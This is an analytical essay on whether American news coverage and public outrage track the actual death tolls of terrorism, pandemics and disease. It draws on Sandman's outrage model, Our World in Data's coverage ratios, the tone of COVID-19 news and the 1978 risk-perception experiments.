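# Does Public Outrage Track the Size of a Threat? News Coverage and American Responses to Pandemics and Security Threats

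## What outrage and the size of a threat mean, and how each is measured

Americans' reactions to a danger often have little to do with how many people it kills. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, while heart disease killed nearly 2,000 Americans a day. Yet nearly six in ten Americans call international terrorism a critical threat to the country. These figures come from Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), which compares causes of death with news coverage. Pandemics, cyberattacks and wars raise a similar question about whether reactions match the death toll.

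Scholars explain the mismatch in two main ways. Many think people misjudge the size of dangers because of mental shortcuts, ignorance or the news they follow. Others think people know roughly how large the dangers are but care about something besides size. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman takes the second view in *Priorities for Preventive Action* and blames much of the confusion on surveys that don't separate beliefs from preferences.

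A threat's hazard is the harm it does or can be expected to do. Risk perception is a person's judgment, which may be wrong, of how likely or how harmful the threat is. Risk priority is how much the person wants government to spend or do about the threat compared with others. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds at a given time. Outrage, in the ordinary sense, is public anger and alarm about a threat, including the sense that someone is to blame or must act.

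Assault rifles cause roughly 100 to 200 deaths a year in the United States, and they are among the most contested subjects in American politics. One voter may want them banned because he thinks the toll is far higher, another because he knows the toll but finds those deaths especially odious, and a third because he sees a ban as a first step toward wider gun control. Only the first voter is wrong about the number of deaths, but all three would give a pollster the same answer, as Friedman points out.

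### Sandman's formula

The word "outrage" owes its place in this field to Peter Sandman, a communication researcher who advised companies and agencies in disputes with angry neighbors. Risk assessors multiply how bad an event would be by how likely it is. Sandman (1993), in *Responding to Community Outrage*, renamed that product "hazard", gave the name "outrage" to everything else that worries the public, and joined the two:

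Risk = Hazard + Outrage

Sandman's formula, risk = hazard + outrage, is a slogan for communicators. It has no units or weights, and he proposed no way to add deaths to indignation. For technical readers he offered R = f(H,O) instead, which means only that risk depends on both. In *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model* (2024), the industrial hygienist George Gruetzmacher preferred to multiply the terms and call the result perceived risk. If the terms are multiplied, a deadly hazard that provokes no outrage counts as no risk, whereas a sum would still include the full hazard. Neither writer offers data that would settle whether to add or multiply.

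Sandman wrote that when a long list of hazards is ranked by expected annual deaths and then by how much they upset people, the two rankings are only weakly related, with a correlation of about 0.2. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation; at 0.2, the rankings share 4 percent of their variation. He cited Environmental Protection Agency studies that also found low correlations, but his book has no footnotes and he named no data set for the 0.2, so the figure is best treated as an experienced consultant's rule of thumb.

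Sandman supported the distinction with a thought experiment. A scientist convinces an audience that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, an industrial pollutant. A second speaker then asks which of the two the government should regulate, and the audience still picks dioxin. Sandman concluded that the preference had never come from a mistaken belief about which causes more cancer. The audience was imaginary, so the argument depends on whether real people would answer as he supposed.

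Sandman's sense of outrage is much wider than anger and includes whether a risk is voluntary, familiar, dreaded or fair, among other things. He conceded that the word "has to stretch a bit" to cover familiarity and memorability. A new virus with no culprit could score high on dread and unfamiliarity without making anyone indignant. Twenty years later, in *Outrage versus moral panic*, Sandman (2013) described outrage as a mixture of disapproval and fear. Moral anger is part of the disapproval, so a frightened public may feel little of it.

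Sandman also admitted that "outrage" refers to both the conduct that provokes people and their reaction to it. This complicates measurement, because a researcher who scores unfairness as part of outrage cannot then test whether unfairness causes outrage.

### Sizing a threat

Researchers can measure the size of a threat by counting last year's deaths, averaging deaths over a longer period, multiplying probability by harm to estimate the expected loss, or describing the worst case. The first three methods produce similar estimates for heart disease but not for terrorism.

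In *Politically Motivated Killers*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, Alex Nowrasteh (2026) counted 3,577 people murdered by terrorists on American soil from 1975 through 2025. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed 2,979 of them, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168, and all other attacks killed 430. The September 11 deaths alone average 119 a year over the 25 years from 2001 through 2025. Even if all 430 deaths from the smaller attacks had occurred in those 25 years, the average would be only 136. For 2002 through 2025, which excludes September 11, the average is at most 18 a year.

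| Period counted | Terrorism deaths per year in the US | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 alone | 16 | Our World in Data |
| 2001 alone | nearly 3,000 | Nowrasteh |
| 2001–2025 | 119 to 136 | calculated from Nowrasteh |
| 2002–2025 | at most 18 | calculated from Nowrasteh |
| 1975–2025 | 70 | calculated from Nowrasteh |

Moving the start date by one year therefore cuts the average by a factor of more than six. Definitions also affect the count, though less. Nowrasteh left out hate crimes without a wider political or social goal, and counted 363 people killed by right-wing terrorists since 1975. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the Justice Department, counted 520 killed by right-wing extremists over a shorter period, since 1990. The 16 deaths in 2023 come from a third source, the Global Terrorism Index, but they look typical of recent years, because an earlier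 tally from the Cato Institute had 79 deaths between the start of 2020 and September 10, 2025, or about 14 a year.

Under any of these choices, terrorism kills far fewer people than heart disease. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 people a day, so it takes less than two hours to kill 136 people and less than two days to match the toll of September 11. The choice of period greatly affects how terrorism compares with other small dangers but hardly affects how it compares with the leading causes of death.

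Two attacks account for 88 percent of the deaths in Nowrasteh's data. Statisticians call this kind of pattern, in which most events are tiny and a few are enormous, a power law. The total depends heavily on whether the period includes one of the enormous events. Nowrasteh's preferred analysis removes both large attacks to show what a typical attack is like. He also argues that terrorism must be a very small problem if removing two events changes the results so much. That inference is weak, because the same would be true of any danger whose harm comes mostly from rare extremes, however large the total. His better evidence is the full count, including September 11, which still gives an American about a 1 in 4 million chance per year of dying in an attack, compared with about 1 in 14,000 for other homicides.

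A record of past deaths can be completely misleading about the rarest and worst dangers. Suppose a hypothetical catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year of killing a million Americans, for an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year. The chance that 25 years pass without it is about 78 percent (0.99^25), and anyone who judged the danger by the deaths in those years would put it at zero. If the catastrophe had struck once in that time, the same method would give 40,000 deaths a year, four times the expected loss.

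Nuclear war fits this description because it has killed nobody on American soil. Pandemics fit it in part. Smaller outbreaks leave a record, but COVID-19 is absent from a table of American causes of death for 2019 and near the top of the table for 2020. Sandman's definitions of hazard give different results for nuclear war. His one-page summary, *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* (Sandman, 1998), equated hazard with the death rate, which would make the hazard of nuclear war nil, while his earlier definition, magnitude multiplied by probability, would not.

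Expected loss is the better measure of such threats, but it requires an estimate of their probability. Sandman harshly criticized risk assessors for guessing how often each step leading to an unprecedented accident would occur, when those steps are unprecedented too, and then multiplying the guesses together. Measuring a threat by its worst case requires no probability, but it doesn't help in choosing between a remote danger and a likely one. Anyone who calls the public's fear of a pandemic or a war excessive is therefore relying on an uncertain estimate. Even someone who worried in 2023 about more than 16 terrorism deaths may have been thinking of another attack on the scale of 2001.

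### Measuring the response

Pollsters most often ask about worry. In August 2026 the polling firm Gallup (2026) asked Americans how worried they were that they or someone in their family would become a victim of terrorism. Eleven percent were very worried and 26 percent were somewhat worried, for a total of 37 percent.

Gallup also asks a question that doesn't mention terrorism, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Researchers use this "most important problem" question to measure salience. Interviewers telephone a random sample of about 1,200 adults and offer no list of answers, and Gallup then sorts the replies into categories. People can name more than one problem, so the percentages can add up to more than 100, as in July 2026, when they totaled 133 (Gallup, 2026). That month 28 percent named the government or poor leadership, 12 percent immigration,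 11 percent the economy in general, 11 percent the cost of living, and 1 percent terrorism. In August, when 37 percent were worried about becoming victims of terrorism, the share naming it rounded to zero in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table.

The same split appeared in June 2009, when two polls about a week apart found that 36 percent of Americans worried about becoming a victim of terrorism and 1 percent named it as the country's top problem, according to Gallup's *Americans’ Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low*. Friedman also describes this split and adds a third measure, how likely people think an attack is. In the polls he cites, about half of Americans worry that a terrorist will kill someone in their family, but most say an attack is "not too likely" or "not at all likely" in the short run, and few name terrorism as the country's most important problem. His figure of about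 half matches Gallup's readings from 2015 but is higher than the average since 1995, which is 41 percent according to Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026).

These answers do not contradict each other. A parent can think an attack improbable, dread it anyway, and still believe that the government's failings are the bigger national problem. The format of the questions also affects the figures. A worry question names one danger, and people can say it worries them without ranking it against others. The most important problem question requires them to think of the danger unprompted and rank it above every other problem, so an issue's share can fall merely because more people name another. The answers also do not track what kills people. The category for cancer, diseases and viruses never reached half of one percent between January and July 2026.

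Small shares also need to be interpreted cautiously. In a sample of 1,200 people, 1 percent is 12 respondents, and because of rounding the actual number could be as low as six. A jump from zero to 20 percent in a month would clearly be a real change, but a move from zero to 1 percent is almost no evidence of one.

Wording matters even among questions about worry. The Washington Examiner's *Twenty-five years later, polls show what Sept. 11 changed — and what didn’t* (2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents in a 2025 Gallup poll worried "a great deal" about another terrorist attack on American soil. A year later, only 11 percent were "very worried" about themselves or their families. The two questions used different scales, but they also covered different worries. An attack somewhere in the country is far more likely than an attack on one's own household, and a person can be alarmed for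 the nation without feeling personally in danger.

Other measures capture the separate parts of the response more directly. Researchers can measure risk perception by asking people how many deaths a danger causes, or which of two dangers kills more, and checking the answers against mortality records. They can measure risk priority by asking where government should put its money, ideally making respondents choose between dangers. Friedman did both in a single survey of 100 risks. Counts of web searches record behavior instead of answers to a pollster, and they can show a change within days. They measure attention but not the motive for it, since a search for the name of a virus may come from a frightened parent, a bored student or an investor.

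Anger is the hardest of these to find in the data because few studies of how the public responds to threats measure it. Most measure worry, attention or priority. Friedman observes that researchers who survey attitudes to risk often ask what "worries" or "concerns" people, or what they consider "risky", and people can answer all three questions without blaming anyone.

Sandman has suggested three ways to measure outrage directly. The first is to count outraged behavior, such as angry letters or hostile posts, which works only once people are already outraged. The second is to ask people how upset they are. The third is to have people rate a situation on each feature he thinks provokes outrage, such as unfamiliarity or lack of control, which can give warning before any anger shows. Sandman named two weaknesses in this third method. Nobody has proved that people who rate a danger as less familiar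 are more likely to become outraged about it. Adding up the ratings also treats every feature as equally powerful, and after forty years of consulting he was sure they are not. He wrote software to get around both problems, but he adjusted its arithmetic until it reproduced the outcomes of his own past cases, so its agreement with those cases is not an independent test. All three methods were made for a company or agency facing a particular community. National polls on terrorism or disease rarely use anything like them, and a high level of worry in such a poll is weak evidence that the public is angry.

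## How news coverage differs from what kills Americans

Most Americans learn about terrorist attacks and new outbreaks from the news rather than firsthand, so a mismatch between the size of a threat and public outrage could begin with what journalists choose to cover. Researchers check whether coverage is proportionate to deaths by comparing the number of articles about each cause of death with mortality records.

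### Articles and deaths in 2023

For their 2025 comparison, Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu of Our World in Data took the 12 leading causes of death in the United States in 2023 and added drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism, which receive a lot of news coverage. These 15 causes accounted for about three-quarters of American deaths that year. The researchers searched Media Cloud, an open database of online news, for articles about each cause in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website.

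Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths and received 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism caused about 1 percent of the deaths and received more than half of the coverage. This imbalance was nearly the same at all three outlets, despite their different politics. Homicide made up 42 percent of the coverage in the Times, 46 percent in the Post and 52 percent at Fox, while terrorism made up 18 percent in the Times and 11 percent at Fox. When the team repeated the search on more than 200 national news sources, homicide and terrorism still made up 53 percent of the coverage.

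The coverage ratio expresses the mismatch for each cause as a single number:

Coverage ratio = share of articles ÷ share of deaths

A ratio of 1 means that a cause's share of coverage equals its share of deaths. In the exact figures that Our World in Data released with its charts, heart disease has 2.827 percent of the Times articles and 29.498 percent of the deaths, so its ratio is 2.827 ÷ 29.498, or about 0.1. It got about a tenth of the coverage it would have had in proportion to its deaths. For homicide, the ratio is 41.949 ÷ 0.97, or about 43.

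| Cause | Share of deaths (%) | Share of Times articles (%) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Stroke | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cancer | 26.6 | 4.1 | 0.15 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Accidents | 7.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Suicide | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| COVID-19 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Drug overdose | 1.8 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Homicide | 0.97 | 41.9 | 43 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007 | 18.2 | 26,000 |

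Our World in Data's own figure for terrorism is lower, at just over 18,000, because the code in its *Media Deaths Analysis* rounds every share to three decimal places. This turns 16 deaths out of 2.3 million (0.0007 percent) into 0.001 percent. Media Cloud's online summary of the Our World in Data study puts the overrepresentation of terrorism at nearly 4,000 times, which doesn't fit the 2023 data at all.

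In 2018 Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, compared deaths from 13 causes with coverage of those causes in the New York Times and the Guardian from 1999 to 2016, and with Google searches. As Owen (2019) reported for Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, Shen found that, relative to their share of deaths, terrorism was overrepresented in the news by a factor of about 3,900 and homicide by a factor of about 31, while heart disease and kidney disease were underrepresented by a factor of roughly 10.

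COVID-19 killed about 50,000 Americans in 2023, and influenza and pneumonia killed nearly as many, about 45,000. But the Times ran more than three times as many articles on COVID-19, a newer disease with a recent history of mass death, as on influenza and pneumonia (822 versus 241).

### How far to trust the ratios

The terrorism ratio divides worldwide news coverage by deaths in the United States. Our World in Data acknowledges that its search picked up articles on terrorism in foreign conflicts, and its search terms included "hostage", "extremism" and "car bomb". Hamas attacked Israel and took hostages in October 2023, so many of the 2,813 Times articles on terrorism that year must have been about events abroad.

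The homicide search has a similar weakness. An article counted if it contained a word such as "assault", "execution" or "killing" and also had a pair of words such as "violence" and "kill" close together, so a report on the war in Ukraine could easily be counted as homicide coverage. Our World in Data reports that false matches occur at similar rates for all causes, but a common word like "killing" surely produces more of them than a medical term like "nephropathy".

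These errors would have to be enormous to change the overall result. Even if half of the homicide articles and nine-tenths of the terrorism articles were irrelevant, removing them would leave coverage ratios of about 35 for homicide and 4,200 for terrorism. The choice of death toll affects the terrorism ratio at least as much. Using the 2001–2025 average of 119 to 136 deaths a year instead of the 2023 toll lowers it from 26,000 to between 3,100 and 3,500. We can safely conclude that terrorism gets thousands of times as much coverage as its share of deaths would warrant, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

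The counting rules also affect the results for common diseases. The team counted only articles that mentioned a cause several times, to exclude obituaries and other passing references. This cut the number of Times articles on cancer from 2,163 to 625 and on COVID-19 from 3,886 to 822. Many of the excluded COVID-19 articles mentioned the pandemic only in connection with schools, the economy or politics. Including them would raise the coverage ratio for COVID-19 from 2.5 to nearly 5. The published search string for heart disease also contains "hease," apparently a misspelling of "disease," which could have caused the search to miss some articles. But the simpler search for single mentions gave heart disease the same 2.8 percent of coverage, so the error probably had little effect.

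The table's figures for overdoses are the least certain. Shen found that the news underrepresented overdoses sevenfold, while the 2023 data show them overrepresented fourfold. Coverage of opioids may have grown, but the newer study also counts only deaths under a single code, for accidental poisoning by narcotics and hallucinogens, while its search terms cover drug use and addiction generally.

### Whether coverage follows deaths over time

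Data from a single year can't show whether journalists respond when a danger grows. To address this, Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, gathered monthly death counts for 14 risks between 1999 and 2020 and searched major American news outlets for articles about each, in a paper published in 2025. The search produced 823,406 articles, according to the *Mortality risks blog* of the university's Computational Social Science Lab.

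In *Death in the news*, his own summary of the research, Isch reports one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Terrorism therefore got about 11,600 times as many articles per death as heart disease. The same calculation for the Times in 2023 gives a ratio of about 275,000. Much of the difference between the two ratios is due to September 11, which falls within Isch's period.

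Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* puts terrorism at 0.00008 percent of all deaths in Isch's data. That would be a few dozen people in 22 years, which is impossible because the period includes the September 11 attacks. They probably printed a proportion as a percentage, in which case the correct figure is 0.008 percent.

Isch also tested whether a risk gets more coverage when it kills more people. It does, but changes in deaths account for only about 2 percent of the changes in coverage. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease roughly followed its rising death toll, while coverage of cancer had no visible relation to cancer deaths. The figure is low partly because deaths from chronic diseases change slowly. Heart disease, for example, kills nearly the same number of people from one month to the next, so deaths can't explain any large swings in its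 coverage.

The number of deaths can affect coverage more within a single kind of danger than across different kinds. Our World in Data's *Why do some terrorist attacks receive more media attention than others?* describes a study of American coverage in which attacks drew more attention if they killed more people, hit government targets or were carried out by Muslims, or if the perpetrators were caught. Editors apparently give deadlier attacks more space, even though terrorism's total death toll has little to do with how much they cover it.

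The comparison also depends on what counts as a cause of death. A death certificate may list heart disease where an epidemiologist would blame smoking. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar and colleagues, 2020) ranked underlying causes by deaths and by mentions in Media Cloud, and found a correlation of −0.02, which is effectively zero. Tobacco caused nearly 16 percent of deaths in 2017 but got the least attention, about 169,000 mentions a year, compared with 841,000 for firearms. Poor diet, another major killer, got the most, with 1.1 million, although an article about eating well need not mention that poor diet causes deaths.

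### Why the news favors rare deaths

Novelty is the simplest explanation. Heart disease kills so steadily that a headline about it would be the same every day, while each murder or plane crash is a new story. Lichtenstein and colleagues found this mismatch between coverage and deaths in their 1978 newspaper counts, long before websites could measure clicks. According to Our World in Data, the pace and reach of news have changed since then. Readers used to get one newspaper in the morning, mostly about their own area, and now get updates all day from across the country and abroad. Covering a larger area gives news outlets more murders to report, even if the murder rate is falling.

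News stories about rare deaths, such as murders, also focus on individual victims, while someone who dies of kidney failure usually becomes part of a statistic. Readers click on stories about individuals more often, and news organizations need the traffic. Our World in Data therefore doesn't blame only editors, and cites the popularity of true-crime podcasts and disaster films as evidence that audiences want this material.

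Shen's search data complicate that explanation. Cancer accounted for 37 percent of the Google searches he compared but only 13 to 14 percent of newspaper coverage. In her 2019 article on his results, Ritchie of Our World in Data observed that searches came much closer than the news to what actually kills Americans. People evidently want different things at different times. The same person may read about a murder and later look up a lump, but only the first helps an editor decide what to put on the front page. Heart disease got just 2 to 3 percent of searches, though, so people neglect it in their searches as badly as journalists do in their coverage.

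### Whether news should match the death toll

Many journalists reject the comparison altogether. Owen recounts that Dan Nguyen, a journalist and programmer at Stanford University, responded to Shen's figures by arguing that nobody should expect coverage to match causes of death and that many readers wouldn't want it to. Our World in Data agrees that an exact match would be absurd, since a newspaper full of stories about kidney failure would soon go out of business.

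There are good reasons for a ratio well above 1. A murder story also covers whether the police caught the killer and whether the courts or the law failed, which citizens need to know however few people die. Death counts also give every death equal weight, although murder victims are often young and people who die of heart disease are mostly old. If the average homicide victim lost four times as many years of life as the average person who dies, weighting deaths by years lost would lower the homicide ratio from 43 to about 11.

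The potential to prevent deaths is a weaker justification for the current mix of news coverage. Ritchie pointed out that coverage can save lives, for example when an article prompts someone with symptoms to see a doctor. By that reasoning, the space a topic gets should depend on how many deaths an article could prevent, not on the death rate. But smoking and much heart disease are preventable, and Pilar and colleagues found smoking at the bottom of the list.

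Isch also compared the remedies discussed in 1,540 of the articles, roughly 100 for each risk. Articles on terrorism and homicide tended to discuss laws and policing, while those on chronic illness tended to discuss diet, exercise and other things individuals can do. Readers could easily conclude that the government is responsible for dealing with terrorism, while patients are responsible for dealing with their own diabetes. That could make terrorism outrage them more, even if they know exactly how many people each danger kills.

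Our World in Data is mainly concerned that readers will mistake how often a cause of death is reported for how often it kills. Death rates from heart disease and cancer have dropped substantially since the 1990s, and its researchers also worry that someone who sees little news about either could assume medicine has made no progress. These concerns don't require news coverage to match the death toll, but they do assume that readers judge how common a danger is by how often they read about it. Counting articles can't show whether readers do this.

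### The tone of COVID-19 news

News can also mislead through tone. Isch scored articles from −10 (most negative) to 10 (most positive) and found that journalists described the sensational risks in more negative and threatening language than they used for chronic illnesses. A pandemic is a harder case because it is both novel and deadly, so heavy coverage is unsurprising.

The economist Bruce Sacerdote and his coauthors Sehgal and Cook studied English-language COVID-19 coverage from January through July 2020. In *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?* (2020), they classified 91 percent of stories in major American outlets as negative, against 54 percent in major outlets abroad. Press reports often cite a figure of about 87 percent, which comes from the team's later analysis and leaves the finding essentially unchanged.

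To calculate these percentages, the team downloaded roughly 20,000 articles about vaccines, rising or falling case counts, and the reopening of schools and businesses. Human readers picked out 200 that were strongly positive or strongly negative. A computer program then learned which two- and three-word phrases distinguished the two groups and used them to estimate the probability that each remaining article was negative. The program used naive Bayes, a method that treats each phrase as a separate piece of evidence and combines them all. As a check, the team measured the share of words in each article that appear in a standard dictionary of negative words.

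Sacerdote and colleagues found that adjusting for article length and timing narrowed the gap in negativity between American and foreign outlets from 37 to 25 percentage points. Smaller American outlets were no more negative than the major foreign ones, so the gap came from the large national newspapers and networks. It was unrelated to politics, since Fox News was about as negative as CNN. Similarly, left- and right-leaning outlets both favored stories about homicide in the 2023 counts.

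A more serious doubt is that the program may have marked some national American stories as negative because they covered Washington. The phrase "White House" was a strong sign of a negative article, and national American outlets naturally mention the White House more than an Australian newspaper does. "Jenner Institute", the Oxford laboratory that developed a vaccine, was a strong sign of a positive article. The dictionary method avoids this problem, and by that measure major American outlets were still more negative than major foreign ones, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. The two methods also gave different results for scientific journals, which the program rated 65 percent negative, close to the average for the whole sample, and the dictionary method placed a full standard deviation below average. Major American outlets do seem to have been more negative than foreign ones, but the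 91 percent figure depends heavily on the method.

Sacerdote and colleagues think readers' preferences explain the negativity. They found that the New York Times's most-read articles on COVID-19 from September 4 to October 6, 2020, were 1.5 standard deviations more negative than average, while its most-read articles on other subjects were 0.6 standard deviations more negative. This fits the idea that bad news attracts readers, but the data cover only one newspaper for about a month, during which President Trump was infected. Editors also influence what people read by deciding what goes at the top of the page. An experiment that randomly varied the tone of headlines would be better evidence of what readers want.

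### Whether the negative tone was a distortion

The most quoted evidence of distortion comes from Sacerdote and colleagues, who report in their abstract that stories about rising cases outnumbered stories about falling cases by 5.5 to 1, even while cases were falling. The article counts in the paper are 3,581 and 676, or 5.3 to 1, for major American outlets between April 24 and June 27.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. By the paper's own account, national cases began rising again around June 15, so the period of "falling" cases includes almost two weeks of growth. The listed search terms for case stories were "increase" and "decrease", so the search may have missed good news described as a "drop" or "decline". Major foreign outlets had an even more lopsided ratio over the same dates, nearly 13 to 1, so the ratio can't support the claim that American outlets were unusual. The higher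 foreign ratio doesn't prove that foreign journalists were gloomier, because cases were rising in some of their countries, including India.

Average tone also had no relation to the number of new cases. Whether that is a fault depends on whether tone should follow new cases or total deaths. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), a study of a 2026 measles outbreak in Bangladesh, found that negative language kept rising into June in line with total deaths, even as new cases fell. By the end of July 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 150,000 Americans. A journalist who writes somberly because of such a death toll has made no factual error, even in a week when infections are down, but readers could still come away believing that the danger is growing when it is shrinking.

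The foreign comparison is a poor test of distortion because the outlets were not covering the same events. The foreign sources are heavily Australian, and Australia had only about 200 COVID-19 deaths by the end of July. Smaller American outlets are a fairer benchmark because they were covering the same epidemic. The program also rated the major outlets about 25 points more negative than these smaller ones, though some of that difference may again be due to coverage of national politics.

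Negative stories can also be useful. About 5 percent of COVID-19 articles in major American outlets mentioned the benefits of masks, compared with 0.6 percent in major foreign outlets. Sacerdote and colleagues concede that American outlets did more to promote protective behavior, perhaps because Americans needed more persuading.

Their evidence on schools has a timing problem. They found that 90 percent of American stories on school reopenings were negative, compared with 56 percent abroad, and contrasted this with research showing low infection rates among students. But much of that research came out in the fall of 2020, after their sample of articles ended, so journalists writing in July could not have known the results.

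Vaccine coverage is the strongest evidence that the tone was misleading. About 24 percent of vaccine stories in major foreign outlets were negative, and the share in major American outlets was 45 percentage points higher after adjustment, the largest gap for any of the three topics. The Oxford Mail reported on February 18 that a team at the Jenner Institute was working on a vaccine and might develop it quickly. The researchers found no story about that work in a major American outlet until April 23, when CNN ran one. It opened with England's chief medical officer calling the chance of a vaccine or treatment within the next calendar year "incredibly small". CNN quoted him accurately, and caution was reasonable at the time, but regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first vaccines that December.

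## Whether skewed coverage skews estimates of danger

Lopsided news coverage affects the public's response only if it changes what readers believe or feel. The best-known explanation of how it changes beliefs comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, which they called the availability heuristic, usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

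Skewed news coverage could easily skew readers' estimates of danger. Someone who reads the paper every day sees hundreds of reports of murders and almost none of deaths from diabetes. When a researcher later asks how many people die each way, the reader quickly thinks of murders, takes this as a sign that they are common, and guesses too high. Few diabetes deaths come to mind, so the reader underestimates them. This explanation fails if readers forget most of what they read, or if they remember the murders but allow for newspapers printing what is unusual.

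### The 1978 experiments

Most of the evidence for this account comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), which covered 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, chose the more common cause of death in each of 106 pairs. Suicide killed 30 percent more Americans than homicide, but only 32 percent of the students chose it, and on average the students judged homicide to be about five times as common. The League members, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed people in Eugene, Oregon, did no better on that pair.

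In another experiment, 74 people estimated how many Americans died of each cause in a year. For scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The team also read the local newspaper, the Eugene Register-Guard, on 184 days in 1975 and counted the deaths it reported. The estimates below come from the group given the motor vehicle figure.

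| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average guess | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

The newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, and people guessed that homicide killed more people than suicide, when in fact suicide killed more. Tornadoes and lightning are easier to compare because they killed about the same number of people. The newspaper reported 36 tornado deaths and only one lightning death, and the average guess for tornado deaths was more than five times the average guess for lightning deaths.

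Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two members of the team, published a companion study of newspapers in 1979. *Charting Death*, the website where Owen Shen presented his later comparison, quotes their finding that articles on homicide outnumbered articles on all diseases by about three to one. The quotation also puts deaths from disease at almost 1,000 times deaths from homicide. The figure is probably a copying error for 100, since the death rates in the 1978 paper give a ratio of 92.

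The table also shows that the average guess for homicide was less than half the true toll, so the common claim that people overestimate homicide needs qualifying. Participants in this group guessed too low for common causes of death and too high for rare ones, with the dividing line at about 800 deaths a year. Vitamin poisoning killed roughly one American a year and never appeared in the newspaper, but the average guess was 237. Rarity alone is therefore enough to inflate an estimate, and people may overestimate deaths from terrorism for the same reason, even without the influence of news coverage.

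To look for errors beyond this general tendency, Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to the guesses, which gave the typical guess for a cause with any particular death toll. The curve predicted a guess of about 4,000 for homicide, so the actual guess of 8,441 counted as a twofold overestimate. Guesses for tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer were above the curve, while those for asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease were below it. The researchers concluded from inspecting the list that people overestimate sensational causes of death and underestimate "quiet killers". They did not test whether dramatic causes as a group were further above the curve than undramatic ones.

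The researchers found that the more deaths the newspaper reported from a cause, the further above the curve the guess tended to be, with a correlation of nearly 0.6. None of their other measures correlated as strongly. This is decent evidence, but it comes from one newspaper and 40 causes, and the researchers pointed out that personal experience could also explain the link, since students may know more people who died in car crashes than people who died of strokes.

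The researchers warned one group that publicity and vividness distort estimates of danger and asked the group to correct for this, but its estimates were no more accurate than those of people who weren't warned. Perhaps the people in the warned group couldn't tell which of their impressions came from the news. Or perhaps the news had little to do with their errors, and they didn't know the numbers.

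### Pachur's reanalysis

The 1978 paper became a textbook example of the availability heuristic, and Kahneman wrote in 2011 that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage". In *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), Thorsten Pachur, a psychologist at the Technical University of Munich, checked whether anyone had replicated the result. He searched 816 articles and asked colleagues on a professional mailing list for unpublished data, looking for studies that covered at least 20 of the 41 causes of death and measured both people's estimates and media coverage. Only two qualified, both coauthored by Pachur: a German study from 2005 with 45 participants and a Swiss study from 2012 with 85.

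The studies measured coverage in different ways. The German researchers counted how often each cause of death appeared in a newspaper archive. The Swiss researchers asked participants how many deaths of each kind they could recall from the media, including films and novels. For the American data, Pachur mainly used ratings of how often people had heard about each cause in the media, and he reached the same conclusion using the 1978 newspaper counts.

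To put everything on one scale, Pachur ordered the causes from least to most deadly and turned each position into a number between 0 and 1:

Relative rank = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of causes − 1)

He calculated relative ranks for media coverage and for people's estimates in the same way, then subtracted the relative rank for deaths from each. In the 1978 data, homicide ranked 29th of the 41 causes for deaths, a relative rank of 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. It tied for the top place in media coverage (0.99) and came 34th in the estimates (0.825). The media therefore placed homicide 0.29 too high, and the participants placed it 0.125 too high. Diabetes was 0.55 too low in the media and 0.20 too low in the estimates.

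Pachur then tested whether dramatic causes in general ranked too high. He labeled 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, using remarks in the 1978 paper and its companion. Neither paper described suicide or pregnancy as either, so he left those two unlabeled. He also had 250 Americans rate how dramatic they found each of the 41 causes.

Pachur reported his results as Bayes factors, which here compare how well the data are predicted by a model that includes how dramatic a cause was and one that ignores it. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if drama matters, and a factor of 0.1 means that they are ten times as probable if it doesn't. Pachur treated anything between a third and 3 as inconclusive. He chose this method because an ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there is no effect. The table gives the factors based on the 250 Americans'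 ratings.

| Data | Participants | Bayes factor for media coverage | Bayes factor for people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 28,120 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 62 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 19,907 | 0.07 |
| All three | 204 | 210,914 | 0.20 |

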